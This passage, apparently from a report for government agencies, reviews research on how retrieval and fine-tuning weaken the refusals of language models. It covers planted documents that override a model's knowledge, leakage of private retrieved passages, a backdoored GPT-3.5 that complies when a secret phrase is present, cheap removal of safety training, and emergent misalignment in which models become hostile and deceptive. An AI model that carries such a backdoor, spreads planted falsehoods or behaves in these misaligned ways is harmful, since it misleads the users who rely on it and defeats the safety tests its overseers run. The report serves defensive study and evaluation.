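Three judge models rated harmfulness separately. Their ratings often differed on individual answers but showed broadly the same trends. Harm was always highest when the documents contained the answer and lowest when they were random, so a longer prompt alone does not make a model unsafe. Relevant but harmless documents clearly increased harm only for Qwen. For Llama, Gemma and Ministral, they left harm at about the original level or below it, which partly contradicts the Bloomberg finding.

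Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, found a stronger effect from relevant documents. They told eight open-weight models to open a web page and use it to fulfil a harmful request. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful, answers averaged 1.80 with no page and 2.66 with a relevant one. Even pages that warned against the harm raised the average to 2.25, while the average with irrelevant pages was 1.72. In one case, a fire warden's page about evacuations led a model to write a bomb threat it had refused to write without the page. The warning pages changed the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet by less than a tenth of a point.

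The two studies may disagree because they made different requests. Indira Saravanan and Fraser asked factual questions, so a model could reply that the documents lacked the answer. Some of Nawal and colleagues' requests were to write something, which a model can do without any particular fact from the page. The order of the steps also affected their results. Scores fell somewhat when the model opened the page in response to a harmless first message and received the harmful request only afterwards.

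### Would a government archive behave like Wikipedia?

None of these studies tested a closed government archive, but the four conditions in *RAG-Safety-Bench* give some idea of what to expect. A personnel office's leave rules would be irrelevant to nearly every harmful request, like the random articles, and might make a model safer. Case files on drug laboratories or reports on weaknesses in power stations would be closer to the condition where the documents contain the answer. The harmful-response rate could then be much higher than in the Bloomberg test, where only 5.3% of document sets contained an answer. The information might also be more dangerous than anything in Wikipedia, since governments close archives partly because outsiders do not have the contents.

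The same answer may be legitimate in such an archive. An investigator who asks how a trafficking ring hid its shipments needs details that a judge model might label unsafe. Retrieval can also make a model refuse harmless questions. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that Llama 3 8B did so more often as the share of harmful retrieved passages grew, and that some mixtures of harmless and harmful passages doubled the rate. An agency with sensitive files could therefore see both more refusals of legitimate questions and more answers to dangerous ones. It would have to test both kinds of question on its own documents to find out.

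### Planted text

The documents discussed so far have been authentic. But a person who can add or edit files can plant false text to change what the model tells other users. Retrieval is meant to make a model follow its documents, so a model that does this well may repeat a planted falsehood even if it learned the correct fact in training.

*In RAG We Trust?* (2026) illustrates how completely documents can override a model's knowledge. The model under test correctly answered 83.7% of questions about well-known subjects without documents. When given true but irrelevant passages and told to answer only from them, it responded in all 147 attempts that it lacked the information. The two conditions used different instructions, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, a model that follows instructions this closely has no independent check on a false passage. If somebody changed a pressure limit in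 an uploaded maintenance manual, the model would probably give the false limit and cite the manual as its source.

Controlling who can add and change documents is therefore a safety measure as well as an administrative one. Shared collections such as CamoGPT's need particular care, because one user's upload can affect another user's answers.

### Private passages and training data

A user may also get the model to reveal passages that the system's owner meant to keep private. In *The Good and The Bad*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built retrieval systems on two collections, company emails and conversations between doctors and patients. With 250 prompts for each collection, they got Llama 2 7B Chat to reveal 107 pieces of personal information from the emails and 89 targeted medical conversations. GPT-3.5 revealed more from both collections, so safety training gave little protection. Summarising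 the passages before passing them to the model roughly halved leakage when the attacker had no particular target, but did little when the attacker wanted something specific. Checking each user's permissions before the search is more dependable.

Zeng and colleagues also found a privacy benefit from retrieval. They tested a small model whose training data included the same company emails. Without retrieval, 5,000 prompts extracted 245 email addresses from the training data. When the system retrieved Wikipedia text, the same attack extracted two. Adding random characters instead of documents reduced the number only to 62. However, when the retrieval collection contained a different set of emails, the system leaked personal details from those.

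Long conversations weaken the benefit. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua, 2026) tested three larger models in ten-turn conversations. Retrieval reduced leakage of training data by 74% to 83% when the system cleared the conversation after each turn, but by only 26% to 38% when it kept the full history. Random passages of the same length produced much of the reduction, so it came largely from the extra text rather than from what the search found. An agency that fine-tunes a model on confidential files and then adds retrieval may therefore leak less of that material, but it cannot rely on retrieval to keep the files secret.

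## The Princeton experiment: harmless training data and Llama 2 Chat

Fine-tuning can weaken a chat model's refusals even when the training data contain nothing harmful. Researchers at Princeton, Virginia Tech, IBM and Stanford reported this in October 2023 in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), which many later experiments take as their starting point. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on ordinary questions and instructions, using the officially recommended settings. The model gave fully harmful answers to 1 of 330 harmful requests before fine-tuning and to 53 afterwards.

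### Two models and 330 requests

The team tested two chat models, Llama 2 7B Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Llama 2 7B Chat had been through Meta's full safety training, and the team could change any of its weights and settings. GPT-3.5 Turbo was then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. Customers can upload training data and pay OpenAI to tune a private copy of it, but the only setting the team could choose was the number of epochs.

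Both models already refused harmful requests, and the team used the same system prompt to test each one before and after tuning. The study therefore provides the comparison that is missing for TRACLM.

The requests came from the lists of forbidden uses that Meta and OpenAI publish. The team collected 30 for each of 11 categories: illegal activity, child abuse, hate and violence, malware, physical harm, economic harm, fraud, adult content, political campaigning, privacy violations and tailored financial advice. It often reworded existing test prompts so that a model could not comply without producing something harmful in its first answer. None of the requests used a jailbreak.

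Qi and colleagues excluded legal advice, medical diagnosis and high-risk government decisions, a category that includes policing and immigration. These uses were forbidden, but OpenAI's models mostly complied with such requests before any tuning. In one trial, the team posed as an official with doubts about an invented visa application, and the model explained how to handle the case. Because of these exclusions, the 330 requests don't cover some of the uses that matter most in government.

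### GPT-4 as the judge

GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5. It was given the company's policy, the request, the answer and a set of scoring rules, and had to explain its reasoning before giving a score. A score of 1 means the model declined or steered the conversation somewhere acceptable, and 5 means it did exactly what the user wanted. The harmful-response rate in this study is the share of answers that scored 5. It does not count answers that scored 4, which contain prohibited material but do not fully meet the request.

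The judge needs to see the request because a harmful answer can look harmless without it. Suppose a parent asks whether a one-year-old can stay home alone for a few hours, and the model replies that a few hours is fine. A filter for offensive words would not flag that reply.

To check the judge, four of the researchers scored 400 answers themselves. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.54 on the five-point scale and 0.79 when they reduced the scores to harmful or not harmful. That agreement is reasonable, but all 400 answers came from versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the judge's accuracy on Llama's answers is unclear. The researchers also used a threshold of 3 to separate harmful from not harmful, while the published rates count only scores of 5.

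The team compared GPT-4's ratings with a cruder method that searches for 49 stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts any answer without one as harmful. When a user asked for a scientific-sounding article linking vaccines to autism, the model wrote one that found no link. The phrase search counted this answer as harmful, while GPT-4 gave it a 1, the least harmful score. For GPT-3.5 Turbo tuned on harmless data, the phrase search gave a harmfulness rate of 44.6%, compared with 31.8% from GPT-4. Both methods showed a large rise after tuning, so that finding does not depend on GPT-4 alone.

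### Three levels of risk

Qi and colleagues distinguish three levels of risk, according to how easily someone could spot the danger in the training data. At the most obvious level, the examples are openly harmful. At the next, they contain nothing offensive but change what the model says it is, so that it puts obedience first. At the last, the data are ordinary and harmless. These are the harmful-response rates, in percent:

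| Training data | Llama 2 7B Chat, before | After | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 openly harmful examples | 0.3 | 80.0 | 1.8 | 91.8 |
| 10 identity-changing examples | 0.0 | 72.1 | 0.0 | 87.3 |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 0.3 | 16.1 | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| Dolly (harmless) | 0.6 | 12.1 | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| LLaVA-Instruct (harmless) | 0.0 | 18.8 | – | – |

The identity figures are the highest of three training lengths. The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt.

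Fine-tuning on only 10 openly harmful examples was enough to undo the safety training. The rate of harmful responses rose to 50.0% for Llama and 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and OpenAI charged less than 20 cents for the tuning. Other researchers also deliberately removed Llama 2's safety training in 2023 at low cost. For example, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) spent under $200 on the work described in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*.

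Harmless data increased harmful answers much less. After training on Alpaca, Llama gave about a fifth as many fully harmful answers as it did after training on 100 harmful examples, though Alpaca has some 500 times as many examples. But a government agency is unlikely to train its model on harmful requests by accident, while nearly every agency that tunes a model will use data that look harmless.

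### The harmless datasets

The Princeton team used the original form of Alpaca, the instruction set that TRAC used for version 2 of TRACLM. In this form, an OpenAI model older than GPT-4 wrote the answers. A typical entry pairs a request for the three primary colours with the answer "red, blue and yellow". Dolly has about 15,000 entries written by employees of the software company Databricks. LLaVA-Instruct has 80,000 entries about pictures and is used to train a language model to work with an image encoder. The team used LLaVA-Instruct only with Llama, and tested the fine-tuned model by sending each harmful request with an image of random noise.

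Qi and colleagues first removed the safety-related entries from the two text datasets, 1,902 from Alpaca and 387 from Dolly, to imitate a developer who takes no safety precautions. This is realistic for an agency, since a set of questions about vehicle repairs would rarely include examples of refusals. But the published versions of Alpaca and Dolly, which still contain these entries, might weaken a model's safety less than the versions in the study.

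After training on Alpaca, Llama still refused most of the requests but fully carried out about one in six. Its average score rose from 1.05 to 1.79. Since 16.1% of the answers scored 5, the rest must have averaged about 1.2, which is possible only if at least two thirds of all the answers still had the lowest score.

The differences between the datasets are less certain than the rise in harmful answers. With 330 requests, chance could move a rate of 16% by about four points in either direction. Variation of that size cannot explain a rise from 1 harmful answer to 53, but it could explain why Alpaca appears worse than Dolly. The paper gives a single figure for each setting, with no range from repeated training runs.

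### Learning rate, batch size and epochs

The damage depended heavily on the training settings. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights. The batch size is the number of examples processed before each update, so smaller batches mean more updates per epoch. With about 50,000 Alpaca examples, an epoch takes roughly 390 updates at a batch size of 128 and roughly 3,100 at a batch size of 16.

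The team trained Llama on Alpaca for one epoch at two learning rates and four batch sizes. The recommended settings were a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 128. These are the harmful-response rates, in percent:

| Learning rate | Batch size 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 15.8 | 16.1 |
| 0.00005 | 46.4 | 37.9 | 31.5 | 34.2 |

The higher learning rate roughly doubled the rate of harmful answers at every batch size. Smaller batches mostly increased it too, although a batch size of 64 produced slightly fewer harmful answers than 128. With the higher learning rate and the smallest batch, the model gave harmful answers almost three times as often as with the recommended settings, after training on the same data. Qi and colleagues suspect that larger and less stable updates pull the model further from its safety training. Smaller batches also produced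 more updates, and the experiment does not separate the effect of having more updates from the effect of their size and instability.

Both models gave fewer harmful answers after five epochs of training than after one. Llama's rate of harmful answers was 16.1% after one epoch, 16.7% after three and 13.0% after five, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 31.8% to 27.3% and then to 23.0%. The team attributes this to overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely and gets worse at other tasks, including writing harmful answers.

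The phrase search partly supports this explanation. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of answers without a stock refusal fell from 44.6% after one epoch to 37.9% after three, so some refusals seem to have returned. The share barely changed between three and five epochs, while the harmful rate as judged by GPT-4 kept falling, which is consistent with the model complying about as often but less competently. The effect of extra epochs remains unsettled, since *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites another team's finding that harm generally increased with the number of epochs.

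Using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning did not make Llama 2 Chat safer in the experiment. After one epoch on Alpaca, the harmful-response rate was 25.2% with LoRA and 16.1% with full fine-tuning, and two other parameter-efficient methods gave 24.8% and 26.4%. Each method was run with its recommended settings, including a batch size of 16 for LoRA. Full fine-tuning with that batch size gave 23.6%, so batch size may account for most of the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

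### How far the result reaches

The size of the effect also depends on the test. The team repeated part of the experiment with AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful instructions, and counted harmful answers with the phrase search. After training on Alpaca, Llama's rate rose from 0% to 5.2%, about a third of the rate on the team's own requests. After training on 100 openly harmful examples, the AdvBench rate was 95.6%. An agency that tested the Alpaca-trained model only with AdvBench would have seen a fairly small problem, although the team's own requests showed a serious one.

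In their 2023 preprint, Qi and colleagues found that safety weakened most in four of the 11 categories (malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning) for both models and all the harmless datasets. The conference version adds tailored financial advice to this list. A treasury department may want its model to discuss personal finances, and harmful financial advice is less serious than working malware, but a fully harmful answer in either category adds the same amount to the overall rate. The team also cautions that it judged harm by the content of the answers. Experts in each field would have to test whether the instructions work in practice.

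Alpaca and Dolly are stand-ins for the data an agency would use. They contain general instructions, nearly always followed by a helpful answer, whereas an agency would more likely train on a narrow set of questions about its own regulations or equipment. The study tested neither such data nor continued pretraining on raw text, which is how TRAC began. The result shows that harmless data can weaken safety training, but it cannot be used to predict how much a particular set of maintenance questions would weaken it.

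Training on Alpaca also made GPT-3.5 Turbo worse at ordinary tasks. On MT-Bench, a test of general ability scored from 1 to 10, its score fell from 8.00 to 6.68. Training on the 100 openly harmful examples lowered it only to 7.46. Alpaca's answers came from an older and weaker model, so training on them probably undid some of OpenAI's chat training along with the refusals. An agency with better data might lose less of the model's ability and fewer of its refusals. The loss of ability can't explain the extra harmful answers, though, because the judge gave a 5 only to answers that carried out the request well.

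In a policy brief, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, members of the same team put the finding more strongly, writing that "most fine-tuning tends to remove the underlying safety guardrails" (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024). For harmless data, "weaken" would be more accurate than "remove", since Llama still refused most harmful requests. Three datasets also cannot represent most fine-tuning. The brief's practical advice is better supported. It recommends that developers warn customers that safeguards may not survive fine-tuning, and that they share the tools and data needed to restore them.

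### Mixing in safety examples

The most direct remedy the team tried was to add safety examples to the training data, each pairing a harmful request with a refusal. It tested this only on GPT-3.5 Turbo. These are the harmful-response rates, in percent:

| Training data | No safety examples | Smallest number added | Middle number | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 openly harmful examples | 91.8 | 72.1 (10 added) | 26.4 (50) | 23.0 (100) |
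| 10 identity-changing examples | 87.3 | 43.3 (3 added) | 40.0 (5) | 13.0 (10) |
| Alpaca | 31.8 | 21.8 (250 added) | 19.7 (500) | 22.1 (1,000) |

Safety examples helped in every case, but no mixture made the model as safe as it was before tuning. With Alpaca, the best result was 19.7%, compared with 5.5% before any tuning, so the safety examples undid a little less than half of the damage. Doubling their number from 500 to 1,000 brought no further gain. The 1,000 examples made up only about 2% of the Alpaca mixture, while the largest additions to the other two datasets made up half. A larger share might have worked better with Alpaca too, though it could also have made the model refuse harmless requests. The team did not measure such refusals. Qi and colleagues point out that OpenAI built the original safeguards with more refined preference training, which a few hundred examples of refusals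 can't be expected to replace.

Screening the training data does not solve the problem. GPT-4 flagged all 100 of the openly harmful examples, but none of the tools, including GPT-4, flagged the identity-changing ones. Even a perfect filter would let Alpaca and Dolly through, because they contain nothing harmful.

The team also recommends testing a model's safety after tuning and holding back any model that fails. This would have caught all the harmless-data cases in the study, but it is less reliable against sabotage. The team built a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave harmful answers to 63.3% of the requests when they included a secret phrase, but to only 4.2% without it, so the model might have passed a routine test. An agency that tunes its own model on its own data has little reason to fear such sabotage, but one that downloads a model tuned by someone else can't rule it out with an ordinary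 test.

### Newer open-weight models

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Qi's test set and found the same weakness in newer models. Full fine-tuning on just 100 Alpaca examples raised the harmful-response rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 6.2% to 75.4%, and that of Qwen2.5 7B from 7.3% to 63.6%. With LoRA, the rates were 2.4% and 4.5% after 100 examples, but 44.8% and 9.1% after 5,000.

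The full fine-tuning also cut Llama's score on the general knowledge test MMLU from 68.6% to 55.0%, so an agency that checked accuracy would probably have noticed a problem. With LoRA and 5,000 examples, the score fell only to 65.3%, so the loss of safety would have been much easier to miss.

Narrower training data can have the same effect. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, tuned three open-weight models with LoRA on seven specific tasks, including mathematics, medical questions and translation. For most tasks, raising the learning rate tenfold reduced safety much more, but it also generally improved accuracy on the task. An engineer who chose the settings by accuracy alone would therefore tend to pick the less safe model.

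## Why harmless training weakens refusals

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why a chat model refuses fewer harmful requests after training on harmless data such as the Alpaca dataset. Each has support from at least one experiment, but none explains every result. More than one may be true of the same model. Much of the early evidence comes from Llama 2 7B Chat, and newer models do not always behave the same way.

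### The opening words of an answer

Llama 2 Chat began 96.1% of its answers to the 330 harmful requests from the Princeton experiment with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly makes such openings more likely, and has much less effect on what the model would write after a different opening.

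They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which expresses how far one set of probabilities is from another. At a given position in an answer, let *p(v)* be the probability that the chat model gives to the next token *v*, and *q(v)* the probability that the base model gives to the same token. The divergence at that position is

D = Σ p(v) ln( p(v) / q(v) )

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two models agree. Both models receive the same preceding text, so D shows how much the chat and safety training changed the prediction at that point alone.

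Suppose someone asks how to get into a neighbour's locked house, and only two first words are possible:

| First word | Base model | Chat model | Chat model after harmless tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| "First" | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

The divergence between the chat model and the base model is 0.60 × ln(0.60/0.05) + 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.95), or about 1.14. Suppose an answer that began with "First" has reached its tenth word. The chat model gives the most likely next word a probability of 0.70 and the base model gives it 0.75, again with only one alternative. The divergence is then about 0.006.

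If the software always picks the most probable word, the chat model writes "Sorry" and refuses. Harmless tuning lowers the probability of "Sorry" by 0.15, so the model writes "First" instead. It then carries on with the instructions, because its later predictions hardly differ from the base model's. If "Sorry" had started at 0.98, the model would still have refused after the same drop. This may be why the model trained on Alpaca in the Princeton experiment kept most of its refusals.

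On real harmful answers, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B both showed this pattern, with much higher divergence over the first few tokens than later. Even a base model becomes fairly safe once its answer starts with a refusal. The Llama 2 7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to between 2.1% and 16.4% when the researchers supplied the first words of a refusal. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer instead, the chat model completed it 42.1% of the time.

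Qi, Panda and colleagues trace this to the way developers train refusals. Annotators do not write refusals that begin halfway through a harmful answer. In preference training, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the harmful text that would follow a different opening, so training never penalizes that text.

If the opening matters this much, holding it steady during fine-tuning should preserve safety. The team tested this by tightly limiting how far training could change the probabilities of the first five tokens, with a much looser limit on the rest. The harmless training data were summaries of chat messages (SAMSum), database queries and school mathematics (GSM8K). These are the harmful-response rates, in percent:

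| Training data | Llama 2 Chat, ordinary tuning | Llama 2 Chat, opening held steady | Gemma 1.1, ordinary tuning | Gemma 1.1, opening held steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | – | 1.8 | – |
| Chat summaries | 23.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| School mathematics | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

For Llama, the limit prevented most of the damage and lowered its scores on the tasks themselves by 0.6 to 4.3 points. Gemma's results are harder to explain, because its refusals are just as uniform, with 96.7% beginning "I am unable", yet ordinary tuning barely affected them. Refusals that depend on their opening words are therefore not always fragile, and some other factor must determine whether harmless data shift those words.

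How far into an answer safety training reaches also depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly safety training suppressed harmful text between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer. Its staged method scored 9.0 on average, compared with 3.3 for standard preference training. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal states distinguish harmful text more clearly as an answer goes on, mainly at the special tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. A model's internal states may therefore contain a usable signal of harm deep into an answer, even as the model continues writing it.

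### Harmless examples that resemble harmful ones

The choice of harmless data also matters. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) searched Alpaca and Dolly for examples that resemble harmful ones in ways a human reader would not notice. They used two measures of similarity to compare the examples with a small set of harmful questions and answers.

One measure was the model's internal representation, the long list of numbers it computes at the last token of an answer. The other was the gradient, which gives the direction in which one training step on an example would move the weights. If *g(z)* is the gradient for a harmless example *z*, *g(z′)* the gradient for a harmful example *z′*, and η the learning rate, then one step on *z* lowers the loss on *z′* by approximately

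η g(z) · g(z′)

The dot is an inner product, as in retrieval. When it is positive, learning the harmless answer also makes the harmful one more likely.

The team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 examples at a time and tested it on AdvBench. These are the average harmful-response rates from five runs, in percent:

| 100 training examples | From Alpaca | From Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 13.0 | 8.2 |
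| Similar to harmful examples in representation | 71.0 | 31.8 |
| Similar to harmful examples in gradient | 66.5 | 53.3 |

Training on 100 openly harmful examples gave 65.8%, so the worst harmless examples did about as much damage as harmful ones.

Many of the selected examples were lists or sums. To test whether the format was responsible, the researchers took 100 random Alpaca examples and rewrote the answers as lists without changing their content. The rate rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. He and colleagues suggest that such data may shift a model's first words from an apology to "1.", in which case the effect would again be partly due to a change in the opening words. Government training data contain many inspection checklists and numbered repair steps, so an agency could easily have this problem without knowing it.

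However, similarity is an unreliable guide to risk. On GSM8K, the representation method got the order backwards. The 100 examples most similar to harmful ones led to a rate of 18.3%, and the 100 least similar led to 47.3%. The gradient method also failed on Dolly when the team ranked examples only by their similarity to harmful answers. The most similar examples led to a rate of 4.9%, and the least similar led to 47.9%. The method worked only when the ranking also accounted for safe answers to the same harmful questions.

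The selected Alpaca examples also raised the rate for other models, from 25.9% with random examples to 57.0% for Llama 3 8B, and from 34.2% to 49.3% for Gemma 7B. Gemma 7B's high rate with random examples shows that Gemma models can lose refusals too. The apparent immunity of Gemma 1.1 may have had more to do with the data and training settings than with the model.

### Overlap with the safety-training data

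A model's safety may also depend on how closely the new data resemble the examples used to train it to refuse. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, suspected that when the two are similar, the model overfits and the new training weakens its refusals more easily.

Meta has not published its safety data, so the team built its own chat models from the Llama 2 base versions. It trained them on general conversations together with safety examples taken from a pool of about 7,800. For each new task, it chose the 5,000 safety examples most similar to the task data, the 5,000 least similar, or 5,000 at random. It then fine-tuned the models on the task. These are the harmful-response rates afterwards, in percent:

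| Model and task data | Most similar safety examples | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Alpaca | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| 7B, chat summaries | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 |
| 13B, Alpaca | 52.8 | 53.3 | 48.7 |
| 13B, chat summaries | 80.3 | 76.3 | 70.0 |

Models trained on the least similar safety examples were always the safest, but the differences are modest. Part of the largest gap, 10.3 points for the 13B model on chat summaries, probably existed before the task training, since the 13B models with the most similar safety examples started at an average of 16.7% and those with the least similar at 10.3%. With only 1,000 safety examples, the order sometimes changed. After training on Alpaca, the 7B model with random safety examples reached 56.3%, compared with 48.3% for the one with the most similar examples.

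Overlap also explains only a small part of the total loss. The 7B model with the least similar safety examples went from 6.7% to 39.7% after training on Alpaca, a rise of 33 points, while the choice of safety examples changed the result by only five points. A version with no safety examples fell from 63.3% to 55.3%, which is consistent with the point that a model without safety training has little safety to lose.

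An agency cannot easily use this result, because measuring the overlap requires the safety data, which developers seldom publish. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that companies offering fine-tuning as a service could make the comparison privately and choose a suitable model for each customer.

### Whether safety has its own directions in the weights

Fine-tuning changes billions of weights, and the whole change can be treated as a single movement, with a direction and a length, in a space that has one dimension for each weight. If safety depended on a few directions and nothing else depended on them, harmless training would weaken safety only by moving the model along those directions. An engineer could then block that part of the movement without losing anything useful.

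Some evidence supports this explanation. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, cite work that locates safety in a small set of weight directions, which broad task training overwrites, though they note that others dispute this finding. They also cite work that finds a refusal direction in the model's internal activity and links its decline to the loss of safety. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, found that a single direction taken from one Llama chat model restored safety, with few side effects, across models tuned from the same base, though the trade-offs were sharper on Qwen models.

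Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested the idea on five Llama and Qwen models, including Llama 2 7B. They subtracted the base model's weights from the chat model's and extracted the main directions of the difference, which earlier work had treated as responsible for safety behaviour. Then they fine-tuned the chat models on mathematics and, separately, on harmful answers.

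The researchers kept only the part of each training change that lay along the supposed safety directions. Mathematics training then generally improved mathematics more than when they kept only the part along random directions, and harmful training also made the models more harmful. The directions therefore had a strong effect on the models in general and were not specific to safety. In another test, the researchers mixed harmful examples into the mathematics data and removed the part of the resulting change that lay along these directions. This made the models less harmful but also worse at mathematics.

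The team also compared the changes with one another and found that harmful training overlapped most with mathematics training. If safety had its own region, harmful training should instead have affected the same directions as the original chat training, since the two push safety in opposite ways.

These results do not necessarily contradict the successful repairs. Moving a model along a direction can make it safer even if doing so also affects other abilities. A repair without side effects would need a direction that affects only safety, and Ponkshe and colleagues found none. They tested only linear directions in models of up to 7 billion parameters, so safety could still be separable in some more complicated way.

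### Scoring individual training examples

Even a direction that is not exclusive to safety may help predict which examples will do damage. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a "danger" direction by training a model on harmful answers and a "safety" direction by preference-training it on safe ones. As they fine-tuned three chat models on Alpaca and Dolly, the weights moved steadily in the danger direction and hardly at all in the safety direction.

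The loss of safety lagged behind this movement in the weights. When the team trained Qwen3 8B on 5,000 Dolly examples, its safety score fell from about 5 to 4 while the weights moved quickly, then dropped below 1 as the movement slowed. An engineer who tested the model only early in training would have seen little cause for concern.

To score a single example, the researchers calculate how one training step on it would move the weights. The score is higher the more the step points in the danger direction, and lower the more it points in the safety direction. They ranked the data by this score, took five groups of 1,000 examples from the highest risk to the lowest, and tuned a separate model on each group. These are the harmful-response rates for Dolly, in percent:

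| Model | Highest risk | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 45.3 | 14.7 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 79.8 | 57.3 | 37.5 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 71.3 | 29.5 | 10.2 | 7.3 | 2.6 |

Across both datasets and two versions of the danger direction, the rates followed the predicted order in 10 of 12 cases. The earlier similarity methods from He and colleagues did worse in the same comparison. Their representation method never produced the predicted order in six attempts, and their gradient method did so once. For Qwen3 8B on Dolly, the examples that the gradient method ranked most dangerous led to a rate of only 3.5%, while those ranked in the middle led to 38.7%.

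A much simpler method, using a reward model to rate the safety of each example's text, usually put the middle groups in the wrong order but separated the extremes nearly as well. The average gap between its riskiest and safest groups was 43.8 points, compared with 49.9 for the new score. Some of the danger may therefore be visible in the text of supposedly harmless data.

The scores carried over from one model to another, including from Qwen3 8B to the 32-billion-parameter version, so an agency could calculate them on a small model before tuning a large one. But they do not fully explain the loss of safety. The researchers defined the danger direction by training on harmful answers, so it is unsurprising that a model becomes more harmful as it moves that way, but that does not explain why training on ordinary questions and answers would push it in that direction.

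### Safety offset learning

*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) looks at how a model would have responded to each training question before tuning. If it would have refused a harmless question and the training data contain a helpful answer, the model learns to answer instead of refusing. It learns the same thing from openly harmful data, but on harmful questions. The researchers call it safety offset learning when a model learns this on harmless questions and then applies it to harmful ones.

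They tested the idea with harmless Alpaca questions, reworded so that a chat model tended to refuse them, and kept the original answers. A safety filter flagged none of the resulting data. After tuning, a judge model rated the answers to AdvBench from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, explicit harmful help. These are the average scores:

| Model | Ordinary Alpaca | Reworded Alpaca | Openly harmful data |
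|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 1.04 | 2.56 | 4.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.13 | 2.82 | 4.64 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 1.00 | 2.08 | 4.59 |

Harmless training weakened refusals when two conditions held together. First, the model had to refuse enough of the training questions before tuning. In four versions of the same 100 examples, Llama 3.1 8B initially refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the questions, and its harm scores after tuning were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, respectively. Second, the refused questions could not share an obvious surface pattern. When they did, the model could learn to ignore that pattern without changing its other refusals. In one pair of tests with nearly equal initial refusal rates, the tuned model answered 5% of harmful requests without a stock refusal when there was such a pattern and 69% when there was not. Each of these figures comes from a single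 training run.

This explanation applies to a situation that government teams are likely to face. An agency whose model wrongly refuses questions about explosives disposal or trafficking may collect those questions, write good answers and train the model on them. Every example would then replace a refusal with an answer. The experiment used artificially reworded questions, so the size of the effect with an agency's own questions is unknown. The team should still test the model afterwards on genuinely harmful requests, as well as on the questions it meant to fix.

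Safety offset learning explains less about the effects of ordinary data. Training on ordinary Alpaca examples hardly changed these three models, and the 100 Alpaca examples that had badly damaged Llama 2 Chat's safety had modest effects, raising the score of Llama 3.1 8B to 1.59. Guo and colleagues found a large loss of safety in that model after full fine-tuning on ordinary Alpaca examples, but this probably has another cause, since the model would have answered nearly all such questions anyway.

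### Emergent misalignment

A model that has lost its refusals answers dangerous requests. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on bad answers in one narrow field starts giving bad answers even to ordinary questions in other fields. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, describe the best-known case, in which Betley and colleagues trained models only to write insecure code. The models then expressed hostility to humans, gave malicious advice about everyday life and behaved deceptively, even though no one had jailbroken them.

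Gulati and Raval looked for the same effect in Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight model that accepts both text and images. They used LoRA to train it on 1,500 photographs of faces, each with a question and a racially stereotyped answer. They then asked it 150 general text questions and 250 questions about everyday pictures, none of them related to the training. A judge model rated three answers to each question from 0 to 100 for misalignment, and the researchers kept the worst. These are the average scores:

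| Model | Text questions | Picture questions |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned, LoRA rank 8 | 1.2 | 39.1 |
| Tuned, LoRA rank 128 | 41.2 | 70.7 |

The original model scored 1.4 on the picture questions. The scores measure severity, not the share of answers that were bad. Using the worst of three answers also makes the scores higher than a typical answer would get, although the trends were the same when the researchers averaged the three. At rank 8, testing with text questions alone would not have revealed the problem.

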